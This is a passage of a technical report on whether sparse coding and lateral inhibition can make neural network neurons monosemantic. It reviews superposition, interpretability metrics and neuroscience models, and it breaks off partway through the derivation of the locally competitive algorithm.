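# Sparse coding and lateral inhibition as routes to monosemantic neurons in neural networks

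## Polysemantic neurons and how interpretability is measured

Sparse coding and lateral inhibition are ideas from neuroscience about how a large population of neurons can represent the world while only a few are active at any moment. Sparse coding describes an input as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. In lateral inhibition, active neurons suppress other neurons in the same layer. Researchers have applied both ideas to artificial neural networks, partly because they hope that a network with few active neurons will be easier to interpret.

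Interpreting a neural network means working out what its parts represent. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, which is one coordinate of a network layer after its nonlinearity (a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero). Cells in the brain are called "biological neurons" in this report. A researcher could list what a network represents neuron by neuron if each neuron responded to one describable property of the input, but many respond to several unrelated properties. The question is whether forcing activity to be sparse gives more neurons a single meaning, and how much it reduces performance or increases network size and computation.

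### One neuron, several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its MLP layers expand each token's vector to a wide layer of neurons, apply a nonlinearity and project the result back. The small model had one MLP layer with 512 neurons, one of which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A researcher learns little from seeing that a polysemantic neuron is active, because any of several things could have activated it.

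Monosemantic neurons also exist. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found one that appears to fire precisely on base64, an encoding that turns binary data into long strings of letters and digits. Their model, which used an activation function that makes neurons compete, also had only one layer, so they could read from the weights which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. It raises the probability of jumbled mixed-case fragments and lowers that of common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron.

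The distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons is partly a matter of judgement. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) show a clear contrast between a neuron that responds to French and one that fires on six unrelated short phrases. They add that much depends on what one accepts as a single feature (a property of the input that a network represents) rather than a combination of related ones. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, no one can fully exclude a hidden link between them, though it is simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things.

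### Why neurons are special directions

A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described along any set of axes. In a word embedding, the table of vectors at the start of a language model, the choice of axes is arbitrary. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse changes the coordinates but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore no reason for any single coordinate to mean anything.

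A nonlinearity removes this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which the function acts, which interpretability researchers call a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

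### Superposition

The leading explanation for why features don't line up with individual neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, then reconstructs the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Its loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features. With five features and two dimensions,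 what the network stores depends on how often the features occur. When all five are always present, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A network can store two features in one dimension with little interference if both are rare. Suppose it stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is present, at 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the network recovers both values correctly. If both are present, at 0.7 and 0.6, then h = 0.1 and most of the information is lost. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, exactly one appears in about 2% of inputs and both appear in 0.01%, so recovery works about 200 times for every time it fails. Storing an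 extra feature helps whenever that feature occurs, while interference hurts mainly when features occur together, which happens very rarely if each is rare.

Those networks applied no nonlinearity to the compressed vector, so they had no neurons in the sense used here. With a ReLU applied to that vector, and ten features for five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when features were present at least half the time. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important features each kept their own neuron, and three more features shared the remaining two. When features were present only 5 to 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic, and the five together encoded eight features.

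"Sparse" therefore has two meanings here. Sparse *features* occur in few inputs and cause polysemantic neurons in the toy models, while sparse *activity*, in which few neurons fire, is the proposed remedy. Elhage and colleagues report that penalizing the summed activations of the hidden layer removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They are cautious about extending these results to real networks, whose true features are unknown. Superposition also depends on training settings, not just data. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), weight decay, a standard term that shrinks a network's weights during training, changed the degree of superposition.

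### Kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are non-zero on any one input, while weight sparsity means that few connections between neurons are non-zero, whatever the input. A network can have either without the other. Weight sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret because the workings of a neuron with only a handful of connections can be traced. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) traces one neuron weight by weight. The sum that enters this neuron's nonlinearity is high on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered" and strongly negative on "is" and "are".

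Activation sparsity can be measured per input, as the number of neurons that fire (called L0), or per neuron, as the share of inputs on which it fires (its density). Average density is average L0 divided by the number of neurons, so if 10 neurons out of 1,000 fire on each token, the average neuron fires on 1% of tokens. But fixing L0 does not determine how firing is spread across neurons. The same 10 neurons could fire on every token while the other 990 never fire. In practice, some units do go unused. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a finished model's activations as a sparse sum of learned features, and 168 of its 4,096 units fired on none of 100 million examples. A neuron with low density can still be polysemantic, since one that fires on one token in a thousand may respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

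### Measuring interpretability

The most direct test of a neuron's interpretability is to show people the texts on which it fires most strongly. In the softmax linear unit study, Elhage and colleagues gave raters about 20 snippets per neuron, with the firing tokens shaded in red. After one to two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters had helped write the paper, but they did not know which of two models a neuron came from. They judged 60 neurons from each model at each of five sizes. Their standards still differed, with one rater passing about 20% of the ordinary model's neurons and the other two passing about 40%. The snippets also seldom included cases where the supposed pattern was present but the neuron did not fire, so raters could mistake a neuron that responds to some writing about music for one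 that responds to music in general.

A larger problem is that a neuron's strong activations can look clean while its weak ones are mixed. Many neurons in the toy models have a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for one or more secondary features, so their largest activations come almost entirely from the primary feature. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their own rating method. They had hoped that neurons with clean strong activations would tend to be clean overall, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when someone is trying to make the strong activations clean. This caveat matters for work on sparse activity because rules that favour the largest activations may specifically make those activations clean.

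The remedy is to sample the whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum, drew examples from all of them, and had a blinded rater (again one of the authors) score the intervals against a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Even a good unit is less specific at low activations. For example, one learned feature in their autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which made up 98% of the tokens at its higher activations but only 25% where it was barely active. This method takes considerable labour, and the study covered only 162 neurons and features.

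A neuron's weak activations are sometimes easier to interpret than its strong ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in OLMo-7B, a language model whose MLP layers, like those of many recent models, multiply two input signals together. The neuron's largest positive activations follow no obvious pattern. A much smaller set, which arises when both signals are negative, clearly marks places where "again" is a likely next word.

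A coordinate can also seem to have one clear meaning because it was tested on only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Those from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated events, and those from novels showed people taking out or handing over objects. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. Raters agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates and 82% of those for random directions in the same space, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. The coordinates belong to BERT's output vector for a whole sentence, not to an MLP layer behind a nonlinearity, so it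 is less surprising that they did no better than random directions. The need to test on several kinds of text still applies to MLP neurons.

People cannot rate every neuron in a whole network, so automated scores have become more common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had one language model describe a neuron and then, from the description alone, predict its activation on each token of new text. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Bricken and colleagues object that the scoring texts mixed top examples with random ones. A sparse unit is inactive on most random text, so the test mainly checks whether the description separates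 large activations from zero. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, adds that the method favours broad descriptions. If a neuron fires on the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a prediction that marks every "stop" can still correlate well with the real activations.

Classification is easier for the scoring model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two versions. In detection, the model decides whether a passage contains the described feature, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones. The AutoInterp score in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses detection. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini describes the top-activating texts and then classifies 20 new ones, 10 on which the neuron fires and 10 on which it is silent. The score is the average accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary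 dense layer scored 0.667 in that study, so any improvement over it has to fall between 0.667 and 1.

This score gives little weight to weak and possibly mixed firings, because *Sparse Transformer* samples active texts in proportion to activation strength. An activation of 4 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one of 0.5. A neuron that responds to two unrelated themes may also score well if its description lists both. A high score therefore means that a short description predicts the neuron's stronger firings, which is close to monosemanticity but not the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) traces most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so comparisons between papers need particular caution.

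Other researchers try to score polysemanticity without any description. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures whether a neuron's top images split into distinct, nameable clusters. In text, words with several senses complicate such measures. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested standard scores on sentences built around ambiguous words. Among the neurons that the scores flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form rather than representing truly different concepts. For example, a neuron for the word "bat" fires on both animals and sports equipment, but this does not clearly make it polysemantic.

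Circuit size is a behavioural measure of interpretability. Researchers choose a narrow task, delete as many neurons and connections as they can while the network still performs it, and count what remains. A small circuit is easier to follow, but the count applies only to that task and does not show that any remaining neuron has a single meaning on other tasks.

All of these tests are therefore proxies. After probing seven models for more than 100 features, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

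### Measuring the price

Interpretability is easy to get if performance doesn't matter. As Elhage and colleagues remark in the softmax linear unit paper, one could replace the network with a linear regression, which would be very readable but perform very badly. A claim about interpretability therefore needs to include how much performance was lost to achieve it.

The basic measure of a language model's performance is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.3 nats is a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Equivalent model size makes small differences in loss easier to judge. If an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.3, an ordinary model with 2 billion reaches 2.1, and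 a modified model with 1 billion also reaches 2.1, then the modification is equivalent to doubling the model's size. In that paper's experiments, a difference of 0.01 nats corresponded to roughly 5% of model size. A model with a good average loss can still be weak at one kind of task, so careful studies test knowledge, arithmetic and reading separately.

Differences in width (the number of neurons in a layer) and compute (the number of arithmetic operations) can confound a comparison between sparse and dense networks. A sparse layer is often wider than the dense one it replaces, and the extra width alone might leave more room for one feature per neuron. *Sparse Transformer* therefore compares its network with a dense model of equal width and with one of equal loss.

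The predicted effect of removing superposition also depends on whether width or compute is held fixed. For a fixed number of neurons, Elhage and colleagues expect a large loss of performance, since a layer with superposition probably performs like a much wider layer without it. But if the number of neurons can grow, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones, of which usually only one is active. This sparse activity might require no more compute than before, provided that the hardware can skip inactive neurons.

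## Sparse coding: learning image features by penalising activity

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow explained this by efficient coding, the hypothesis that the brain represents its input with as little redundancy as possible. Edges, on his account, are suspicious coincidences. Many pixels change together along a line, so a single edge detector can stand for all of them. Ideally the activity of each detector is also statistically independent of the activity of the others. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, connect this goal to sparse activity through entropy, the average amount of information in a signal. For two detectors,

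H(u₁, u₂) = H(u₁) + H(u₂) − I(u₁, u₂),

where I is the information that they share. If the code preserves all the information in the image, the left side stays fixed, and lowering the entropy of each detector must lower what they share. A detector that is simply on or off has an entropy of 1 bit if it is on for half of all images, but only 0.08 bits if it is on for 1%. Keeping detectors mostly silent is therefore one way to reduce redundancy, though it does not guarantee full independence.

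### The model and its cost

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this argument into a learning algorithm. Their model treats a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) + ε(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y), φᵢ is a dictionary element (a pattern the same size as the patch), and aᵢ is that element's coefficient. Only the coefficients change from one patch to the next. ε is the part of the patch that the dictionary doesn't capture. The 1996 paper leaves it out of the equation, and later versions of the model include it as random noise.

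Training minimizes a cost that combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity:

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The constant λ sets how much error is acceptable in return for less activity, and σ sets the scale on which the penalty measures the coefficients. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for the function S, with similar results. All three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread over many. Suppose σ is 1 and the squares of two coefficients add up to 1. With S(x) = |x|, the penalty is 1 if one coefficient is zero and 1.41 if the two are equal in size. With log(1 + x²), the penalties are 0.69 and 0.81. A penalty on the squares themselves would be 1 in both cases and so would not favour sparse activity.

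Minimizing E also has a probabilistic interpretation, which Olshausen (1996) derives in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that each coefficient is drawn independently from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so that it is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Minimizing E for a given patch then finds the most probable coefficients. For example, S(x) = log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution. Under this interpretation, the penalty expresses the assumption that a few independent causes produce each image.

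### The inner loop: finding the coefficients

Learning takes place in two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the coefficients for one patch until the cost stops falling. They change according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ).

The term bᵢ measures how well element i matches the patch, by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing the results. Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between elements i and j in the same way. S′, the slope of the penalty, pushes each coefficient toward zero.

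The overlap term can keep an element inactive even when it matches the patch well. Suppose elements A and B each have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is an exact copy of A. The patch matches A with a strength of 1 and B with a strength of 0.8, so a layer that only compared patterns would make both active. If the penalty is |x| and pushes every active coefficient down with a strength of 0.1, A's coefficient settles at 0.9, because 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0. The overlap with A then subtracts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from B's match of 0.8. The remaining 0.08 is less than the penalty's 0.1, so B stays at zero.

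B is inactive on a patch that it closely resembles, because A accounts for the patch better. An element's activity is therefore more specific than its match to the image, and it is no longer a linear function of the image. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggest that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in the cortex. Because active elements suppress others that overlap with them, the same equation describes a circuit with lateral inhibition.

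This selectivity requires more computation. An ordinary network layer computes its activations in a single pass, but sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for every patch. Olshausen and Field solved it with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, and stopped when the objective function changed by less than 1%.

### The outer loop: updating the dictionary

The outer loop changes the elements. Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm subtracts the reconstruction Î from the patch and moves each element toward the remainder, in proportion to that element's coefficient:

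Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over many patches, and η is the learning rate. An active element takes on some of the structure that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, while an inactive element doesn't change. The penalty removes weak coefficients before the dictionary learns from the error, so the dictionary develops elements that lose the least accuracy without those coefficients.

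This rule can reduce the penalty by lengthening the elements, without making the code sparser. In the example, A's coefficient was 0.9 rather than 1, so the remainder is a faint copy of A, and the update makes A longer without changing its shape. If A grows to a length of 10, the same equation gives it a coefficient of only 0.099, and the reconstruction reaches 99% of the patch's brightness. Both the error and the penalty have fallen, but the code is no sparser than before because A is still the one active element. Olshausen notes that the elements would grow without bound unless they were controlled in some way.

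Olshausen and Field closed the loophole by continually adjusting the length of each element so that all the coefficients kept the same variance. If an element grows and its coefficient shrinks, the adjustment shortens the element again. Olshausen calls keeping the elements normalized "rather ad hoc", but some control over their length is essential. A ReLU network with a penalty on its activations alone has the same loophole. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten reduces its penalty without changing the network's output or making any neuron fire less often.

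### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Most of the variation in such photographs is in low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes of brightness over large areas, which would otherwise dominate the squared error. They therefore whitened the images, which evens out the variation across frequencies. They also filtered out the highest frequencies to avoid artefacts of the square pixel grid. They then cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the processed images and used them to train a dictionary of 192 elements, which started as random patterns. They updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

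The great majority of the learned elements look like short pieces of edge. They are localized, meaning each occupies a small part of the patch, except for those with the lowest frequencies. They are also oriented, with light and dark bands running in a particular direction, and band-pass, responding to detail of a certain fineness but not to much coarser or finer detail. Together they cover the range of positions, orientations and scales.

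Simple cells, a type of cell in the primary visual cortex, have receptive fields with all of these properties. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light across the visual field that excites or inhibits it. No earlier learning algorithm had produced a full set of such patterns from natural images. For a fair comparison, Olshausen and Field also mapped each coefficient's response to single spots of light, as a physiologist might, and found receptive fields very similar to the elements. Their measurements match those of simple cells reasonably well, but not exactly. The elements cover an average range of 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and are 1.3 times as long as they are wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

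Training also made the code sparser. At the same penalty setting, the average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 bits with random elements to 4.0 bits with learned ones. Kurtosis, which is high when values are mostly near zero but occasionally large, rose from 7 to 20. This sparsity came with a reconstruction error equal to 10% of the image variance.

### Why principal components are not edges

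Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to describe data compactly. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and the resulting coefficients are uncorrelated. On natural images, it gives global patterns. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 components for patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Most look like waves that fill the patch, and they resemble no known receptive field in the cortex. A few leading components seem oriented, but only because they combine a small number of low frequencies.

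PCA misses edges because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations determine how strong each spatial frequency is in an image, but not how the waves of different frequencies line up, and a sharp edge exists only where many of them line up in one place. Randomizing the alignment while keeping the strength of every frequency turns photographs into noise whose principal components look identical to those of real photographs.

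Olshausen and Field (1996) show the same limitation in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, using a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new image with similar statistics, but the new image had no lines. When they instead used the joint statistics of blocks of only 3 by 3 pixels, the lines reappeared. Pairs cannot capture even a short line because it involves at least three pixels at once.

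Making the outputs uncorrelated also doesn't determine which axes to use. Many different sets of filters do this, and if the outputs have equal variance, any rotation of them is uncorrelated too. Bell and Sejnowski compare PCA with a symmetrical whitening filter that also decorrelates the outputs but consists of spots one pixel wide. As with a word embedding, something else has to determine the axes. A sparsity penalty does so because its value changes when the code is rotated. With S(x) = |x|, the vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, which rises to 1.41 after a rotation by 45 degrees. Sparse coding therefore has a privileged basis even though its reconstruction is linear.

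### Independent component analysis finds similar filters

Bell and Sejnowski also obtained edge filters, but they used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Independence is a much stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. ICA multiplies the patch x by a square matrix of filters W to give outputs u = Wx. Their version passes the outputs through an S-shaped function and adjusts W to maximize the joint entropy of the result, with no explicit sparsity penalty. They trained it on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four natural scenes of trees, leaves and similar subjects.

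Most of the 144 ICA filters were localized and oriented. Their outputs were sparse, with an average kurtosis of 10.0, compared with 3.7 for PCA and 4.5 for the symmetrical whitening filter (a Gaussian scores 0 on this scale). The ICA outputs were also closer to independence than those of the other two methods.

The two studies agree partly because their algorithms are closely related. Olshausen shows that both fit the same model, in which independent causes add up linearly to make an image, but simplify the mathematics differently. Bell and Sejnowski assume that there is no noise and that there are exactly as many elements as inputs, while Olshausen and Field assume that the noise is small. Bell and Sejnowski also acknowledge that their S-shaped function implicitly assumes sparse causes. Their result therefore confirms that finding edges does not depend on a particular penalty or optimization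 method, but it does not show that a system with no preference for sparse causes would find them.

Some details of the learned features depend on how the researchers prepared the images. A filter (what the algorithm multiplies the image by to get an output) can differ in shape from the corresponding element (what that output contributes to the image). Bell and Sejnowski's filters were localized, but the matching elements were edges that stretched across the whole patch. When they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, the elements became localized and covered several scales, as in the earlier work. Most of their own filters were also very thin, which they concede partly supports Roland Baddeley's objection that maximizing kurtosis would produce filters two pixels wide. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Dario Ringach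 later observed important differences between ICA components and the simple cells of macaques.

Researchers disagree about how much efficiency the edges add. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) describes conflicting estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes than PCA and similar methods. Some studies found that the dependencies beyond pairwise correlation were generally insignificant, while others put the extra gain at more than 100%. If the low estimates are right, a code made of edges is far easier to read than one made of global waves but hardly more efficient, so training a network only for efficiency would do little to favour edges.

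ICA takes much less computation to apply than sparse coding, since one matrix multiplication gives all the outputs. However, it lacks the overlap term that kept element B silent in the example, and its dictionary cannot be larger than the input. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) list the limit on dictionary size as a drawback of both PCA and ICA, along with the lack of a separate model of noise.

### Larger dictionaries

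A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has dimensions. By a later estimate, the 1996 dictionary was overcomplete by a factor of roughly two. It had only 192 elements for patches of 256 pixels, but filtering removes much of the variation in a patch. In 2009 Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland estimated in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* that about 100 independent dimensions remain in a filtered patch of this size.

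Like superposition, an overcomplete dictionary has more patterns than dimensions. But sparse coding gives each pattern its own coefficient, and the inner loop determines which patterns are present. A researcher can then read the coefficients instead of the mixed pixels.

Olshausen and colleagues tested what additional elements contribute. They first trained a dictionary of 100 elements, one for each independent dimension, on about a million patches. The elements were still localized and oriented, and about 20 of the 100 coefficients were active on an average patch. They then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, with 10%, 5% or 1% of coefficients active. As either size or sparsity increased, the elements split into distinct families. The 1,024 elements of the largest and sparsest dictionary included long ridges suited to contours, round blobs of various sizes, and gratings. The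 researchers suggest that the blobs represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines.

Competition between elements makes the blobs easier to interpret. As plain linear filters, they would respond to almost anything of the right size, including edges. In a sparse code, a long edge activates a ridge element instead, and the blob stays inactive even if it matches the image quite well. An active blob therefore indicates a part of the image that a blob describes better than a ridge or grating does.

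For a dictionary of a given size, accuracy fell as the researchers allowed fewer active coefficients. Across the nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, the ratio of signal to error ranged from 27 decibels to 3.2. At 27 decibels the error is about 0.2% of the signal's variance, and at 3.2 it is almost half.

Even a large dictionary does not have a separate element for every feature. The position of an edge varies continuously, and Olshausen and colleagues point out that a feature usually falls between two or more elements. Several coefficients then represent it together, and their relative values change as the edge moves. A single edge in the image therefore activates a small group of elements, even though each element may have a clear meaning.

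### Why the elements are readable

Olshausen and Field were trying to explain cells in the cortex and did not test interpretability. The dictionary elements are readable because each one is a small picture that can usually be described by its position, orientation and scale. Their readability depends on the images having sparse causes, on training for reconstruction, and on the dictionary having enough elements.

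The evidence is most direct for sparse causes, because Olshausen and Field also trained their algorithm on artificial images whose causes they had chosen. They built separate sets of images from isolated pixels, gratings that filled the image, and overlapping striped patches, with only a few components active in each image. The algorithm recovered the components in every case. The grating result shows that the algorithm has no built-in tendency to produce localized elements, so the short edges it learned from photographs reflect the structure of photographs. In Gaussian data, by contrast, pairwise correlations describe everything, and there are no sparse causes to find.

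However, edges are an easy case because a linear filter can detect them directly from pixels. Bell and Sejnowski note that recognizing something despite changes in its position, size or lighting requires more than a linear filter, and Olshausen and Field left the more complex responses of later visual areas unexplained. An edge element's activity doesn't show whether the edge belongs to a tree or a rock. The experiments support the claim that sparse coding can recover simple features that add up linearly, but not the stronger claim that it can recover concepts.

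Reconstruction forces the dictionary to cover the whole image. Minimizing the penalty alone would set every coefficient to zero. Because the code must also rebuild the patch, the dictionary has to include structure that occurs often. ICA has no reconstruction error in its objective, but its filter matrix is invertible, so the patch can be recovered exactly from the outputs. Both methods preserve most or all of the information in the image but rearrange it differently.

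An overcomplete dictionary is not necessary for learning readable elements such as edges, although it allows more specialized ones. Olshausen and colleagues obtained oriented features with a dictionary of 100 elements for about 100 dimensions, and Bell and Sejnowski did so with 144 filters for 144 pixels. A dictionary still needs at least as many elements as there are causes to give each cause its own element.

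When a network is trained to predict labels or tokens, its loss depends only on the prediction and not on reconstructing the input. The network can therefore discard whatever does not help it predict, and nothing in the loss directly discourages it from combining two features in one neuron. Sparse causes are probably still present, since they are a property of the data. It is less certain that the network has enough neurons, and if superposition is the right explanation for polysemantic neurons, it does not. Adding a sparsity penalty would reduce the network's activity but would not give it a reconstruction goal or more neurons.

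## How lateral inhibition computes a sparse code

In the equation that Olshausen and Field used to find their coefficients, active elements suppress others that overlap with them. Nervous systems have a similar process called lateral inhibition. In 1956 Haldan Hartline, Henry Wagner and Floyd Ratliff described it in the eye of the horseshoe crab, where a light-sensitive unit responds less strongly when the units around it are lit.

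Lateral inhibition sharpens contrast. Suppose a long row of receptors receives light of strength 10 on its left half and 20 on its right half, and each receptor's response is its own light minus a fifth of the light on each of its two neighbours. Most receptors on the left respond at 6 and most on the right at 12. The last receptor on the dark side has one bright neighbour and responds at only 4, while the first on the bright side responds at 14, so the border stands out. Neighbouring receptors usually receive similar light, so inhibition mainly removes what their signals have in common.

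Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, cite recordings in which visual cortical responses to natural images became sparser and less correlated when the image covered more of the visual field. They attribute both changes to inhibitory connections between cells.

### A network that learns its own inhibition

In 1990 Peter Földiák designed an artificial layer that learns which of its neurons should inhibit each other. The activity of neuron i is

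yᵢ = f(Σⱼ qᵢⱼ xⱼ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ − tᵢ),

where xⱼ is an input, qᵢⱼ is a forward weight, wᵢⱼ is the strength of inhibition from neuron j, tᵢ is a threshold, and f is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Each neuron's activity depends on the others, so the network updates them all repeatedly until they stop changing. It then adjusts its weights and thresholds in proportion to the following amounts:

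- forward weights: Δqᵢⱼ ∝ yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)
- inhibition: Δwᵢⱼ ∝ yᵢ yⱼ − p², with wᵢⱼ never below zero
- threshold: Δtᵢ ∝ yᵢ − p

The forward rule is Hebbian. It strengthens connections between units that are active together, which moves a neuron's weights toward the inputs that activate it. The threshold rule makes each neuron fire on a fraction p of inputs by making it harder to activate when it fires too often. The inhibition rule is anti-Hebbian, so neurons that fire together come to suppress each other more. If p is 0.1, two independent neurons should fire together on 1% of inputs. If two neurons fire together on 5%, the inhibition between them grows until they fire together on only 1%.

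Földiák (2002) writes in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* that simulations suggest these rules together produce a sparse code with little loss of information. Familiar patterns activate few neurons, while new or rare ones activate combinations of more neurons. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) list later networks that also combine Hebbian forward learning with learned lateral inhibition, first with continuous activities and then with spikes.

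One of these is SAILnet, the network that Zylberberg and colleagues trained on Olshausen and Field's photographs. Its 1,536 spiking neurons received patches of 256 pixels and together fired an average of 75 spikes per patch. The neurons learned small spots, edge-like patterns with several light and dark bands, and long edge detectors. Together, these covered the range of shapes recorded from macaque simple cells.

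Inhibition also helped the forward weights learn. In Olshausen and Field's update, the change in one connection depends on the reconstruction error, and therefore on the activity and weights of every other unit. A biological synapse is unlikely to have all of that information. SAILnet's rules use only information available at each connection or neuron. Zylberberg and colleagues show mathematically that the local forward rule approximates the non-local one if activity is very sparse and uncorrelated, and the thresholds and inhibition keep it that way. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* expresses the same idea as a constrained optimization. The network minimizes an approximate reconstruction error, while each inhibitory weight acts as a penalty that rises until a pair of neurons meets its target for joint activity.

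SAILnet's neurons inhibit each other directly, but a cortical neuron that excites its targets generally does not also inhibit other cells. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* describes a variant that accounts for this by passing the inhibition through separate inhibitory neurons.

Inhibition learned from joint activity differs slightly from inhibition based on overlap. Two neurons with similar patterns tend to become active on the same images, so the anti-Hebbian rule makes them inhibit each other. But it does the same to neurons with quite different patterns that occur together. The eyes and mouth of a face occupy different pixels, and an accurate description of the face might need both. A rule that favors independent activity would still discourage the neurons for eyes and mouths from being active together, or lead the network to learn some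 other division of the face.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*, proposed a network whose inhibition comes directly from the dictionary. Their locally competitive algorithm (LCA) finds the coefficients for a fixed dictionary, and its equations follow from the sparse coding cost. Take S(x) = |x| as the penalty, give every element length 1, and allow only coefficients of zero or more. Halving the squared error, which only changes the scale of λ, gives

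E = ½ |x − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

As before, bᵢ is the match between element i and the input, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements i and j. The slope of the cost with respect to aᵢ is

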